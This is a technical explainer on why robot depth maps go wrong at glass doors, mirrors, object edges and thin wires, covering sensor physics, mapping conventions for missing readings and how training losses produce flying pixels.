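# Where depth maps fail robots: glass, mirrors and several surfaces in one pixel

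## What a depth map records, and what it leaves out

A depth map is an image-sized grid that stores one distance for each pixel, normally to the nearest surface in that direction. Robots use depth maps to work out where they can drive, fly or reach. Some cameras measure depth directly. A learned depth model, which is a neural network trained on images with known distances, estimates it, often from a single colour photograph.

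A depth map stores one distance per pixel, which works well for walls, furniture and most other opaque, matt objects. Problems arise at glass doors, mirrors and the outlines of objects, where one pixel can receive light from two surfaces at different distances, or light that seems to come from a place where nothing stands. The robot still gets a single distance for that pixel, and if it is wrong, the robot may plan a path through a pane of glass or stop for an obstacle that does not exist.

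### From a pixel to a point in space

Each pixel collects light from one narrow direction, called its line of sight or ray. A colour photograph doesn't record how far along the ray the surface lies, so a bright patch may be a postage stamp close by or a poster far off. A depth map adds a measure of distance. Open Robotics' *Depth Images*, the specification for depth data in the widely used robot software ROS, defines depth as the distance in metres along the camera's Z axis, the line along which the camera points. This is usually slightly less than the straight-line distance from the lens to the surface. A flat wall that faces the camera squarely has the same depth at every pixel, although its corners are farther from the lens than its centre.

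With the camera's calibration, a pixel and its depth give a point in space. *UNCLE-Grasp* (2026), a method for robotic strawberry grasping, uses the standard formula for a pixel in column *u* and row *v* with depth *d*:

$$X = \frac{(u - c_x)\,d}{f_x}, \qquad Y = \frac{(v - c_y)\,d}{f_y}, \qquad Z = d$$

Here *f<sub>x</sub>* and *f<sub>y</sub>* are the focal lengths in pixels, and (*c<sub>x</sub>*, *c<sub>y</sub>*) is the pixel where the camera axis meets the image. For a camera with *f<sub>x</sub>* = 600 and *c<sub>x</sub>* = 320, a pixel in column 620 with a depth of 2 m gives a point 2 m ahead and 1 m to the right. With a depth of 6 m, the same pixel gives a point 6 m ahead and 3 m to the right. A depth error moves the point only along its ray, so the wrong point still lines up with the photograph.

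Repeating this for every pixel produces a point cloud, a set of 3D positions. ROS's *Nodes and Components* lists a ready-made component for this. Mapping software then commonly turns the cloud into an occupancy map, a grid whose cells are occupied, free or unknown, and a planner searches that grid for a path. A reading at 6 m usually marks the cell at 6 m as occupied and the cells between the camera and that point as free.

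### Layers, and a corridor with a glass door

Glass complicates the phrase "the nearest surface" because light from farther surfaces comes through it. In *Seeing and Seeing Through the Glass*, Wen, Zuo and colleagues (2025) follow the ray outward and count a new layer each time it passes from one medium to another, such as from air to glass. In their example of a pot with a glass lid, the front of the lid is layer one, the back is layer two, and the inside of the pot is layer three. The number of layers varies from pixel to pixel, and a pixel aimed at a brick has one.

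A camera in a corridor faces a closed glass door 2 m away and a wall 6 m away. If the pane is 1 cm thick, a ray through its middle meets layers at 2.00 m, 2.01 m and 6.00 m. The two faces of the pane are too close together for the difference to matter for navigation. Wen and colleagues score only the odd-numbered layers, since an even-numbered layer is usually at nearly the same depth as the one before it. In *One Scene, Two Depths*, Xu, Xue and colleagues (2026) count only two layers, the transparent foreground and the visible background. By that count, the door pixel has two correct depths, 2 m and 6 m, but the depth map can store only one.

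If the depth map stores 2 m, the distance to the door, the robot can stop before reaching it. But the map leaves out everything behind the door, including the wall, a person at 5 m who is about to come through, and the rest of the corridor.

If it stores 6 m instead, the wall is in the right place, and neighbouring pixels may well show the person and the route. But the door is missing, and the clearing step marks the cells that the glass fills as free.

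A stored value of 4 m would be worse than the depth of either the door or the wall, because it would place a surface in empty air halfway along the corridor. The map would omit both real surfaces and contain an obstacle that doesn't exist.

A miss is a solid surface that is absent from the robot's depth map or its map of the surroundings. A phantom is a surface that the map places where nothing stands. A phantom in an occupancy map causes false blockage, meaning free space that the map wrongly marks as occupied. *GlassGuard* (Guo, Lin and colleagues, 2026), which describes a system that adds architectural glass to robot maps, formally defines two requirements for every small cube of space the robot has observed. If the cube contains glass, the map must mark it occupied ("no miss (safety)"). If it contains no physical surface, the map must mark it free ("no spill (usability)"). Either condition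 is trivial to meet alone, by marking every cell occupied for the first or every cell free for the second. In the corridor, a depth of 2 m meets both conditions, 6 m breaks the safety condition, and 4 m breaks both. The 2 m map also misses the wall, but that miss is harmless for a robot that has to stop at the door anyway.

### Mirrors, edges and hidden surfaces

If a mirror replaces the glass door, the camera sees a reflection of the room. Oregon State University's *Plane Mirrors* defines an image as the appearance of an object at a location where the object is not. A flat mirror puts that location as far behind the glass as the object is in front of it. A wall 2 m behind the camera is 4 m from the mirror, so its image appears 4 m behind the mirror and 6 m from the camera. That is the same depth as the wall behind the glass door, but here the depth map both misses the mirror and records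 a phantom wall.

The reflected wall is not a layer in the sense above, because the straight line of sight ends at the mirror and the light path turns back towards the robot. A depth of 2 m therefore describes the straight line ahead completely and leaves out only the reflection. Wen and colleagues kept reflected surfaces out of their synthetic data by turning off reflection in transparent materials when they rendered the true depths. Mirrors are still hard because almost all the light in the pixel comes from the reflected scene.

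An open doorway, a mirror, a display screen and a window can all produce the same picture of a corridor, as *Less Than Meets the Eye* (Karim, Samin and colleagues, 2026) points out. The researchers simulated matched scenes with a doorway, a screen and a mirror whose starting views agreed to far less than a pixel, and a classifier given only that view did no better than chance. Moving the camera often distinguishes mirrors and screens from a real corridor, because their contents shift differently. It helps much less with a glass door, because a clear pane and an open doorway produce identical image motion in the basic model. When the researchers added the pane's own weak reflections, some camera movement singled out the pane in 22.7% of the simulated pane scenes. These results come from simulated glass and camera movements of at most 30 cm, but they mean that even a better method for interpreting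 a single photograph can't be counted on to find a perfectly clean glass door.

Object edges cause a different problem, even when everything in the scene is opaque. With a focal length of 600 pixels, each pixel covers a patch about 3 mm across at 2 m and 1 cm across at 6 m, so one pixel at the rim of the door's steel frame can collect light from both the frame and the wall. Bian, Xu and Gao (2026), in *Modeling Depth Ambiguity*, trace a common fault of learned depth models to such pixels. When a pixel could belong to either surface, a model trained to output one depth tends to give a value between the two. This places a point in the empty space between the surfaces, which researchers call a flying point, and the 4 m reading in the corridor is an example.

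At the edge, each part of the pixel has one depth, and the depth of either the frame or the wall is acceptable for the whole pixel. At the pane, the depths of the glass and the surface behind it are both correct across the entire pixel. Bian and colleagues model this difference by making the candidate depths at edges compete for a total probability of one, while allowing several depths to hold at once on transparent objects.

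These cases differ from ordinary occlusion. If the glass door were wooden, no light from the wall at 6 m would reach the camera, and the wall would be missing from both the photograph and the depth map. *3D Scene Reconstruction with Multi-layer Depth and Epipolar Transformers* (2019) also treats the omission of such hidden surfaces as a limit of depth maps, and records several surface intersections per ray to include them. Its layers include surfaces that a model has to infer without any direct light from them. *Depth Any Seen* (Xu and Huang, 2026) excludes geometry behind opaque surfaces, and this narrower definition is the useful one for glass. As Xu and colleagues explain, an opaque object blocks the background's light, whereas with glass the light from both surfaces adds up in the same pixel. A depth map with one value per pixel therefore has to discard information about the glass scene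 that the image contains.

### Three sources of failure

A wrong value at the glass door can come from the format, the sensor or the learned model, and each needs a different fix.

A depth map fails when a task needs more than one distance at the same pixel. Wen and colleagues mention taking an item out of a transparent container, where a robot hand needs the distances to both the container's wall and the item behind it. No sensor or model can fit both into one number. A robot that must stop at a glass door and keep track of the person behind it has the same problem.

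A depth sensor fails when it returns nothing or returns the wrong surface. *Mirror3D* (Tan, Lin and colleagues, 2021) describes both failures in common depth cameras such as the Microsoft Kinect and Intel RealSense. These cameras emit infrared light and depend on a strong return, but a mirror gives them either no signal or a highly unreliable one. Different sensors can also give different depths for the same pane of glass. Ultrasound can detect the glass, as Xu and colleagues point out, while a laser scanner's beam may pass through it to the scene beyond.

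A missing reading is easier to handle than a wrong one because the format can mark it. ROS uses a special "not a number" value, or a zero in the raw format. But Open Robotics notes that programmers commonly store an invalid reading as the maximum range plus one, and a later program can then mistake "no measurement" for "nothing nearby". A reading of 6 m through the door has no mark and looks like any other valid depth.

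A learned depth model can predict the wrong surface from an image. Karim and colleagues ran twelve published depth models on 123 photographs with hand-marked mirrors. On average, the models placed the surface behind the mirror glass in 36.9% of the photographs. The predictions did not use depth sensors, so the error arose between the photograph and the output, although some photographs may have held too little evidence for any model to do better.

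*Enhancing Glass Surface Reconstruction via Depth Prior for Robot Navigation* (Zheng, Yu and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that takes the shape of the scene from a learned model and the scale in metres from a depth camera. The system failed in two separate ways. In some cases the model gave the depth of objects behind the glass. In others the camera returned plausible but wrong depths over a pane so large that they spoiled the scale of the whole image. Both failures produce a wrong map, but a better model would fix only the first.

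Sensor errors can also become model errors. Tan and colleagues found that widely used indoor datasets, including NYUv2, Matterport3D and ScanNet, have noisy or missing depth on reflective surfaces. Researchers who test against these datasets usually either skip the mirror pixels or treat the wrong values as correct.

### Why the first surface would be enough to avoid the door

To avoid a collision, the robot needs only one of the corridor's distances, the one to the first visible surface. This is the nearest surface, opaque or transparent, that the line of sight meets. Karim and colleagues use nearly the same idea, which they call the "first physical surface", meaning the nearest one that would stop a probe. An ordinary depth map, which stores one number per pixel, can store 2 m at the door, and that would keep the robot from hitting the glass.

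Zheng and colleagues recorded depth video with an iPhone 17 Pro in the lobbies of two campus buildings with glass doors and built a 3D map of each. In one lobby, they also planned routes on two maps, one from the raw sensor depth and one from their corrected depth. Both maps came from depth images with one number per pixel. The planner treated the glass doors as open space on the raw map and laid a path through them, but it went around them on the corrected map. The planning test covered one lobby and used recorded maps, and no robot followed the routes, so it is better evidence for the point about the format than for any claim about how often robots would crash.

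The format does contribute indirectly. A model can record only one surface per pixel, so its training labels need a convention for which surface to choose. Xu and colleagues argue that labels from different sensors and rendering programs follow different conventions, and that a model trained on the mixture develops its own tendency towards the glass or the background. A consistent convention helps a good deal. Wen and colleagues took Metric3D V2, a published model with a single output, and trained it further on synthetic images in which every label gave the frontmost surface. The model then put four points on frontmost surfaces in the right order of depth 75.20% of the time, up from 55.14%, with the output format unchanged.

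## How glass and mirrors mislead cameras and lasers

Four kinds of light-based depth sensor are common on robots. A passive stereo camera compares two ordinary images taken side by side. An active stereo camera also projects a pattern of infrared dots onto the scene. A time-of-flight camera times the return of its own infrared light at every pixel, and a lidar times the return of a sweeping laser beam. They all work well on a matt wall, which scatters light in every direction, so some reaches the sensor whatever the angle. Glass and mirrors scatter very little light. They let it through or reflect it in one direction, so the sensor measures some other surface or gets no reading.

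### How much light a pane returns

The Fresnel equations give the share of light that a smooth boundary between two materials reflects. When the light arrives perpendicular to the surface, that share depends only on the two refractive indices, which measure how much each material slows light:

$$R = \left(\frac{n_2 - n_1}{n_2 + n_1}\right)^2 = \left(\frac{1.5 - 1}{1.5 + 1}\right)^2 = 0.04$$

Air has a refractive index of 1 and ordinary glass about 1.5, so each face of a pane reflects about 4% of the light. The two faces together reflect about 8% and transmit about 92%. *VisAGGE* (Foster, Sun and colleagues, 2013), a method for mapping glass with a lidar, gives the same figures. Light that travels to a wall behind the pane and back crosses the glass twice, so about 85% of it gets through (0.92 × 0.92). The wall behind a clean pane therefore appears almost as bright to a sensor as a wall with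 nothing in front of it.

A pane tilted at 45° reflects about 5% of the light at each face, slightly more than it does head-on. But the reflected light leaves at the same angle on the other side of the perpendicular and misses the sensor. Dust, smudges and tiny flaws in the glass scatter a little light in other directions, and this is often all that a sensor receives from a tilted pane.

### Stereo cameras

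A stereo camera has two lenses a known distance apart, and its software looks for the same detail in both images. A nearby detail shifts more between the images than a distant one. If *f* is the focal length in pixels, *B* the distance between the lenses and *δ* the shift in pixels, the depth is

$$Z = \frac{f\,B}{\delta}$$

A camera with a focal length of 600 pixels and lenses 6 cm apart faces the corridor with a glass door at 2 m and a wall at 6 m. Between its two images, a detail on the door would shift by 18 pixels and a detail on the wall by 6. A clean door has no details, so the software matches the wall and reports 6 m. If the pane also reflects a faint image of the room, the two images contain competing details. *When Depth Lies* (2026), a benchmark on misleading depth at mirrors, lists this mixing of foreground and background as a cause of ambiguous matches. A compromise shift of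 12 pixels would give 3 m, where there is no surface. Fingerprints and stickers on the glass give the software details to match, but only at the pixels they cover.

A stereo camera can find plenty of detail to match in a mirror's reflection. Its two lenses see the reflected room from different positions, just as they would see a real room behind the mirror, so the shift between their images gives a depth behind the glass. The match can be as sharp as one on a real wall, so a filter that discards uncertain matches would probably keep the wrong depth.

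Passive stereo struggles with blank walls and dark rooms because their images contain too little texture to match, as *Towards Ultrafast Depth Sensing Via Active Event-based Stereo Vision* (2026) explains. Active stereo adds texture by projecting infrared dots. Most of the dots pass through a clean pane and land on the wall behind, which makes it easier to match the wall instead of the glass. How well the pattern shows up on the glass depends strongly on the angle, according to Słomiany, Dybała and colleagues (2026) in *Material Identification of Scanned Objects*. Dirt on the glass scatters some of the dots and can produce a few correct points.

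If the camera faces the pane squarely, it may also pick up the glare of its own projector. Because the glare is the projector's mirror image, a successful match on it gives a distance of 4 m for a pane at 2 m.

For *Reliability-Guided RGB-D Sensor Fusion for Glare-Resilient Navigation Costmaps*, Tsai (2026) drove a robot past polished floors, glass walls, automatic doors and glossy tiles. The robot carried an Intel RealSense D435, a widely used active stereo camera, and its depth images had holes and large spikes. Tsai attributes these errors to reflections that distort the dot pattern the camera projects, dots that pass through the glass or bounce away, and sunlight that saturates the infrared image.

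Zheng and colleagues' work on glass reconstruction gives an idea of how often raw depth is wrong around glass. They took 917 indoor images with glass from an existing dataset of building scans, marked points on the solid structure around each pane, and fitted a plane through them to get the true depth of the glass. In 316 of the images, the raw sensor depth was off by more than 3% on average. This average covers the whole image, so an image with a small pane could stay under 3% even if the pane's depth was badly wrong.

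### Time-of-flight cameras

A time-of-flight camera lights the scene with infrared and measures the delay before the light returns to each pixel. The distance is half the delay multiplied by the speed of light. A surface at 2 m gives a delay of about 13 billionths of a second.

Hopkins, Murali and colleagues (2025), in *Real-Time Glass Detection and Reprojection using Sensor Fusion Onboard Aerial Robots*, mounted such a camera, a PMD Flexx 2 VGA, on a 280 g drone. When the camera faced a pane almost squarely, light bounced straight back and made a small bright spot in the depth image. The spot gave the correct distance because its light had travelled to the glass and back, whereas glare in active stereo gives the wrong depth. The rest of the pane looked like empty space.

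The researchers wrote a detector that looks for a bright circular spot surrounded by missing data and fills the empty region with the spot's depth. It also uses an ultrasonic sensor to remove readings from farther objects. They then carried the drone by hand towards a pane. The table shows the detector's recall, the share of glass spots that it found.

| Approach to the pane | Nothing behind the glass | Objects behind the glass |
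|---|---|---|
| Head-on | 96% | 79.6% |
| At 5° | 83.3% | 41.3% |

These figures are for the detector rather than the bare camera, but they show how easily the spot fails as a cue. A tilt of 5° and some furniture behind the glass cut recall by more than half. The camera's horizontal field of view is 56°, so the spot falls outside the image if the drone approaches at more than 28° from the perpendicular.

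Many time-of-flight cameras send out light whose brightness rises and falls millions of times a second and measure how far the returning wave lags behind, rather than timing single pulses. At 20 million cycles per second, a lag of one full cycle corresponds to 7.5 m. If a dirty pane at 2 m and a wall at 3 m return equally strong light to the same pixel, the two waves add up to one wave whose lag corresponds to 2.5 m, so the camera reports a surface in empty air. Foster and colleagues note that laser scanners using the same principle are also more sensitive to background objects.

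At a mirror, the camera measures the whole path to the reflected objects and back, so its depth readings are too long and fall behind the mirror. The exception is a bright spot where the camera faces the mirror squarely.

### Why a lidar detects a pane only near the perpendicular

A lidar measures time in the same way, but with one narrow beam at a time. Guo and colleagues note that compact models commonly use infrared light with a wavelength of 905 nm. Glass transmits this light much as it transmits visible light.

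A lidar receives either a very strong reflection from a pane or almost none. If its receiving lens has a radius of 1 cm and a white wall stands 2 m away, only about one part in 50,000 of the beam enters the lens, because the wall scatters light over a whole hemisphere. A pane at the same distance reflects 8% of the beam in a single direction. If the pane is exactly perpendicular to the beam, nearly all of that 8% can return to the lens, making the glass thousands of times brighter than the wall. But if the pane is at a distance *d* and tilted by an angle *θ* from the perpendicular, the reflected beam lands 2*d* tan *θ* to the side. At 1 m, a tilt of only 2° shifts the beam by 7 cm, so it misses the lens.

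Several laboratories have measured this peak:

- Słomiany and colleagues scanned a 7 mm pane with a Hokuyo UTM-30LX at distances from 0.5 to 5.6 m. The returned intensity was highest close to 0° and then dropped rapidly to almost nothing, whereas white cardboard showed no such peak.
- Jiang, Miyagusuku and colleagues, in *Glass Confidence Maps Building Based on Neural Networks Using Laser Range-finders*, placed a related scanner, the Hokuyo UTM-30LX-EW, 1 m from glass and from a white wall. The wall's intensity hardly changed with the angle. The glass was extremely bright near 0° and sometimes undetectable at large angles. Even near 0°, the readings from the glass became sparse and noisy as the distance grew.

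The sideways miss is a likely reason for that loss with distance. At 5 m, an error of 0.2° already moves the reflected beam by 3.5 cm.

Whether a lidar detects glass also depends on what is behind it. When light returns from two surfaces, many lidars report only one distance, which Foster and colleagues found is probably that of the brighter return. They measured how often a lidar detected a pane 1 m away at each angle. With a wall 1 m behind the pane, detection was almost certain within a band about 2° wide and rare outside it. With nothing within 20 m behind the pane, the lidar detected the glass over a very wide range of angles, because faint scattered light is enough when there is no brighter return. Dirt scatters more light and so widens the band, although Foster and colleagues warn that smudges and cluttered backgrounds make its limits very hard to predict.

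If a lidar detects glass up to an angle *α* on either side of the perpendicular, the visible patch has a width of

$$w = 2d\tan\alpha$$

At 0.5 m with a tolerance of 5°, this gives 2 × 0.5 × 0.087, or about 9 cm. The table also includes a tolerance of 1°, which corresponds to the 2° band with a wall behind the glass.

| Distance to the pane | Patch width at ±1° | Patch width at ±5° |
|---|---|---|
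| 0.5 m | 1.7 cm | 8.7 cm |
| 1 m | 3.5 cm | 17.5 cm |
| 2 m | 7.0 cm | 35.0 cm |

The patch shrinks as the robot approaches. At 0.5 m, the sensor detects only a tenth of a door 90 cm wide, even with the generous tolerance. In practice the tolerance narrows with distance, so the widths for 2 m are probably too large. *Mapping with Reflection* (2019) reports that, for the Velodyne HDL-32E, the angle at which the return becomes too weak depends on the distance.

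A lidar with several beams stacked vertically has the same limit in height, so the patch is a small disc. The Velodyne VLP-16, used in *LiDAR-Based Glass Detection for Improved Occupancy Grid Mapping* (Tibebu, Roche and colleagues, 2021), spreads 16 beams over 30°, about 2° apart, so a 2° band contains roughly one of them. Tibebu and colleagues add that vibration and uneven ground can disturb the alignment. In Foster and colleagues' atrium test, a standard occupancy map retained only 13% of the glass walls, even though the lidar had detected them from some positions.

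Lidars differ considerably in what they record at glass. For *3DRef*, Zhao and Schwertfeger (2024) carried three lidar models through the same buildings and compared every point with a labelled 3D model of the rooms. The table gives the shares of all points recorded on an office floor with large windows and glass railings but no mirrors.

| Lidar | On the glass | Behind the glass | Reflected phantoms |
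|---|---|---|---|
| Ouster OS0-128 | 2.17% | 3.64% | 1.67% |
| Hesai QT64 | 7.76% | 5.46% | 3.41% |
| Livox Avia | 5.33% | 19.28% | 14.34% |

For each point on the glass, the Livox recorded 3.6 points behind it and the Hesai 0.7. The comparison isn't exact, because the sensors have different fields of view and the table leaves out beams that returned nothing. All three lidars can record more than one return per pulse, so one pulse could record both the pane and the wall behind it. But across the whole dataset, 62.2% of the points behind glass were the first return of their pulse, so the extra returns probably added nothing about the pane for most of these points.

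### Mirrors: a correct time and a wrong position

A lidar or time-of-flight camera places each point at the measured distance along the direction of the outgoing light. If a mirror reflects the light, the sensor still places the point as if the light had travelled in a straight line.

The point then appears at the object's mirror image. Bouferroum, Alla and colleagues (2026) give the formula in *MirrorGuard*, a defence against mirrors placed at the roadside to deceive vehicles. If *q* is the real position of the object, *m*<sub>0</sub> any point on the mirror and *n̂* an arrow of length one perpendicular to its surface, the object appears at

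$$q' = q - 2\,\big((q - m_0)\cdot \hat{n}\big)\,\hat{n}$$

The expression in the large brackets is the object's signed distance from the mirror plane. Subtracting it once along *n̂* would move the object onto the mirror, and subtracting it twice moves the object to the same distance on the other side.

Suppose a robot at (0, 0) faces along the first axis towards a flat mirror 2 m ahead, and a chair stands 3 m to its left, at (0, 3). If *n̂* points away from the robot, the chair's signed distance from the mirror is −2 m. The formula then places the phantom chair at (0, 3) + 4 × (1, 0) = (4, 3), which is 5 m from the robot and 2 m behind the mirror.

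The light's actual path has the same length. The beam towards (4, 3) hits the mirror at (2, 1.5) after 2.5 m, then travels another 2.5 m to the chair. The round trip is 10 m and takes 33 billionths of a second, the same as for a real chair at (4, 3). The sensor times the light correctly and gets only the direction of the last 2.5 m wrong. Bouferroum and colleagues point out that defences that look for forged laser pulses miss attacks of this kind because the pulses are genuine.

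The formula doesn't contain the robot's position, so the phantom stays at (4, 3) while the robot moves, as long as the chair stays still and the beam still crosses the mirror. Repeated scans therefore show the phantom in the same place.

Brightness is a weak clue that a laser point is a phantom. The laser light reflects off the mirror on the way out and again on the way back, so the phantom's brightness is the real surface's multiplied by the square of the mirror's reflectance. A mirror that reflects 90% of the light leaves 81%, which makes a white wall look slightly greyer. Bouferroum and colleagues point out that a test for darkness alone would also remove dark asphalt and shadows. An ordinary camera loses light to the mirror only once, because the room's lighting already illuminates the reflected objects.

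The same rule applies to windows. When a lidar faces a pane squarely, a reflected object appears at 0.08², or about 0.6%, of its normal brightness. At 75° from the perpendicular, a pane reflects nearly 40% of the light, and the phantom has roughly 15% of the normal brightness. A robot driving along a glass wall scans much of it at such steep angles, which may help explain why Zhao and Schwertfeger's lidars recorded phantoms on a floor without mirrors.

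*Detection and Mapping of Specular Surfaces Using Multibounce Lidar Returns* (2022) describes scans of a mirror about 2 m from the sensor and of a single-pane window. The light in the chair example bounces three times, off the mirror, the chair and the mirror again. The window also produced three-bounce returns, although they were fainter. Only returns that had bounced once ended up in the right place on the map. A lidar can still register the mirror itself where the beam is nearly perpendicular to it, or where dust scatters some light back, but the map also contains a much larger phantom scene.

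### When no reading comes back

A sensor can also receive too little light to measure anything. This often happens when a lidar beam hits a clean pane at an angle and there is nothing behind the glass for a long way. It also happens when a mirror reflects the beam toward something out of range, or when an object is too dark or too close.

A robot therefore can't tell from a missing reading whether the path is clear. Bennewitz, Stachniss and colleagues write in *Utilizing Reflection Properties of Surfaces to Improve Mobile Robot Localization* that one generally can't distinguish a reading that failed because a surface reflects poorly from one where nothing was in range. In their experience, readings rarely failed with a large SICK laser scanner but often failed with the small Hokuyo URG-04LX, which is light enough for humanoid and flying robots.

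ROS tries to distinguish the reasons a distance reading can be missing. Open Robotics' *Informational Distance Measurements* uses "not a number" for faulty measurements, minus infinity for objects that are too close, and plus infinity for beams that found nothing in range. Before that, drivers commonly reported "no return" as exactly the maximum range, so a sensor with a 10 m limit gave the same reading for a wall at 10 m as for no wall at all. The definition of plus infinity assumes that there is likely no object within range. This assumption is reasonable for matt walls, but it can be wrong for a tilted glass pane, which can give the lidar the same empty result as an open hall.

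Mapping software often goes further and turns the missing reading into free space:

- According to MathWorks, MATLAB's occupancy map treats any distance at or above the maximum range as free along the whole ray.
- The mapping program Cartographer inserts points beyond the maximum range as empty space of a length that the user sets.
- The older ROS Wiki describes an option that converts infinite values to the laser's maximum range.
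- Nav2's *Obstacle Layer Parameters*, the documentation for the current ROS navigation software, lists a similar option, which is off by default.

If a beam aimed at the glass door in the corridor returns nothing and the program fills the gap with a maximum range of 10 m, the map shows 10 m of open floor, straight through the door and the wall behind it. A false reading of 6 m would also miss the door, but it would measure the distance to a real wall.

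Programmers have a practical reason to treat missing readings as open space. If the software ignores them, it can't erase old obstacles, so a person who walked past leaves a permanent mark on the map. Campus Rover's *costmap clearing part 2* describes this problem with a camera whose range ended at 10 m. The camera reported missing readings as "not a number", and the developer wrote a filter that replaced them with 9.9 m so that they could clear the map. But the same notes explain that the camera also gave "not a number" for objects that were too close and for surfaces that returned no light. The filter turned both of these into open space. On the help forum ROS Answers, one reply recommends a similar conversion but notes that the original behaviour can be a safety measure against mirrored surfaces.

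Tsai's robot uses a small neural network to score the reliability of each depth pixel. A rejected reading neither adds an obstacle nor clears space. Cells without evidence stay unknown, and the planner may not cross them. When more than 40% of the pixels are unreliable, the robot slows from 0.50 to 0.15 m/s. In trials with severe glare, the standard system collided 14 times in 98 runs and Tsai's collided once in 105. Tsai changed several things at once, so the trials don't show how much of the improvement came from the rule about unknown space. The rule also causes problems in large halls, where a short-range scanner gets no return in many directions because the walls are too far away. The URG-04LX, for example, has a theoretical limit of 5.6 m, and a robot that treated every such gap as impassable could hardly cross an empty lobby.

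## Pixels that cover several distances: edges, wires and railings

Solid, matt objects also produce wrong depths when they are thin or when a pixel falls on their edge, because the pixel then receives light from two surfaces, as at the rim of the steel door frame. The area a pixel covers grows with distance, and so does the spot a laser beam lights up.

### How much a pixel or a beam covers at 10 m

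For the D435i, a sister model of the stereo camera on Tsai's robot, RealSense's *D430 Series* gives a horizontal field of view of 87° and up to 1280 pixels per row. At a distance *d*, one pixel therefore has a width of

$$w = \frac{2d\tan(43.5^\circ)}{1280}$$

This comes to 4.4 mm at 3 m, the far end of the camera's ideal range of 0.3 to 3 m, and to 15 mm at 10 m.

A lidar beam covers a wider area than a camera pixel. The datasheet for Ouster's *OS1 Mid-Range High-Resolution Imaging Lidar* gives a beam 9.5 mm wide at the sensor that spreads by 0.18°, so at 10 m it is about 41 mm wide. A 6 mm cable at that distance fills 40% of a camera pixel but at most about 19% of the laser spot. A 1.2 mm wire fills 8% of the pixel and at most about 4% of the spot. The rest of the light comes from whatever is behind the cable or wire.

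Stereo software blurs the depth map further because it compares small windows instead of single pixels. Jiang (2026), in *Which Depth Estimator for Jetson AGX Orin?*, tested the stereo program libSGM, which uses windows of 9 × 7 pixels. In the D435i's images, the longer side of that window would cover about 13 cm at 10 m.

A lidar also leaves gaps between its beams. According to Hesai's *JT16 16-Channel Mechanical Lidar User Manual* (2026), the sensor's beams are 1.2° apart horizontally when it turns ten times a second, and an average of 2.67° apart vertically. At 10 m, the gaps are about 21 cm wide and 47 cm high, so a horizontal cable can hang between two rows of beams without touching either.

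### Why training yields the mean or the median

At the D435i's full resolution, a wire 1.5 m from the camera that fills 30% of a pixel's width is less than 1 mm thick. But robots often work with much smaller images. If the image has only 64 columns, each pixel covers 44 mm at 1.5 m, so a 13 mm pole fills 30% of a pixel and a wall 6 m from the camera can fill the rest.

A training label gives one depth per pixel. If the label is the depth at a random point inside the pixel, then among many pixels that look like this one, 30% have the label 1.5 m and 70% have the label 6 m. The network can't tell them apart, so it gives all of them the same output *x*. With squared error, the average penalty is

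$$L(x) = 0.3\,(x-1.5)^2 + 0.7\,(x-6)^2$$

The penalty is lowest where its slope is zero:

$$0.6\,(x-1.5) + 1.4\,(x-6) = 0 \quad\Rightarrow\quad x = 0.3 \times 1.5 + 0.7 \times 6 = 4.65$$

This is the mean of the labels, and nothing stands at 4.65 m.

With absolute error, the average penalty for predicting a depth of *x* metres is 0.3|*x* − 1.5| + 0.7|*x* − 6|. Moving *x* one metre from the pole towards the wall adds 0.3 m of error on the pole labels and removes 0.7 m on the wall labels, so the penalty keeps falling until *x* reaches 6 m. This is the median of the labels, and the pole disappears from the depth map.

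Some models learn the logarithm of depth, or inverse depth, which is proportional to the shift that a stereo camera measures. This changes the mean but not the median.

| Training penalty | Output for the mixed pixel |
|---|---|
| Squared error in depth | 4.65 m |
| Squared error in the logarithm of depth | 3.96 m |
| Squared error in inverse depth | 3.16 m |
| Absolute error in any of the three | 6 m |

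In every row, the map marks the pole's position as free. The median is arguably the more dangerous output, because a depth of 6 m looks like a clean view of the wall, while a flying point at least looks odd. As the robot approaches, the median jumps to the pole's depth once the pole fills more than half of the pixel, at about 90 cm for the 13 mm pole and the 64-column image.

Real networks don't follow the median rule exactly. Bian and colleagues point out that popular models such as Depth Anything 3 train on a form of absolute error and still produce flying points. In their explanation, a model with a single output can only switch a pixel from the wall to the pole by moving its depth through the empty space between them, and for ambiguous pixels it often stops partway. Also, by the arithmetic above, when the pole fills about half of the pixel, every depth between the two surfaces has nearly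 the same absolute error, so training hardly pushes the output out of the gap.

Some of these errors may come from the training labels. *DepthMaster* (2026) lists blurred outlines and severe flying pixels among the main problems of depth data from real sensors. It filters out pixels whose depth differs sharply from their neighbours' and sharpens outlines with a model trained on synthetic images. Such a filter could also delete real wires, since a wire one or two pixels wide consists entirely of edge pixels.

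### Flying pixels in point clouds

In a point cloud, flying pixels form a ramp of points between an object's outline and the background. Jiang measured how common they are in ten indoor scenes from the Middlebury stereo dataset. Jiang checked only pixels near a jump in depth, and counted a point as flying if it lay more than 5% behind the nearest surface in the neighbourhood and more than 5% in front of the farthest. Before counting, Jiang corrected the overall scale of the single-image models.

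| Method | Input | Edge pixels that received a depth | Flying points among them |
|---|---|---|---|
| MoGe-2-L | one image | 100% | 46.1% |
| Depth Anything V2-S | one image | 100% | 25.8% |
| Depth Anything 3 Metric-L | one image | 100% | 16.6% |
| Light ESS | stereo pair | 100% | 8.8% |
| ESS | stereo pair | 100% | 3.8% |
| libSGM, quarter resolution | stereo pair | 59% | 9.4% |
| libSGM, full resolution | stereo pair | 45% | 1.1% |

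MoGe-2-L had the lowest overall error of the single-image models once their scale was corrected, but it had the most flying points. Edge pixels made up only 1.7% of the total, so its flying points added less than 0.1 percentage points to the average error. A developer who chose a model by the usual benchmark score would not notice them. Jiang works for NODAR, which sells stereo vision, but the gap between the two groups is wide and the code is public.

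libSGM got its low figure by leaving pixels out. It matches the left image to the right and the right to the left, and rejects pixels where the two results disagree, which removed more than half of the edge pixels at full resolution. Whether those holes are safe depends on what the mapping software does with missing readings.

Lidars produce mixed readings too, although the readings often jump between surfaces instead of blending them. Rife and Li (2026), in *Characterizing Lidar Range-Measurement Ambiguity due to Multiple Returns*, followed single lines of sight over 30 to 50 scans from nearly stationary sensors. Readings from a flat wall varied with a standard deviation of 2 cm, while readings through a tree in a car park were up to 2 m apart. At a window about 11.2 m away, 3 of 30 scans appeared to hit the pane and the others the room behind it. Averaging such scans would put a surface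 in empty air.

Some lidars return distances that fall between two surfaces. Hesai calls these interstitial points and offers a filter for them on certain models, but leaves users to evaluate the risk of turning it on. One risk is that the filter removes a thin obstacle, since a few isolated points in front of a wall could also be a cable.

### What happens when software shrinks the image

A thin obstacle can disappear when software shrinks a depth image, even a perfect one. When a full-width D435i image is reduced from 1280 columns to 64, each new pixel combines 20 original columns, and the 13 mm pole at 1.5 m spans only 6 of them.

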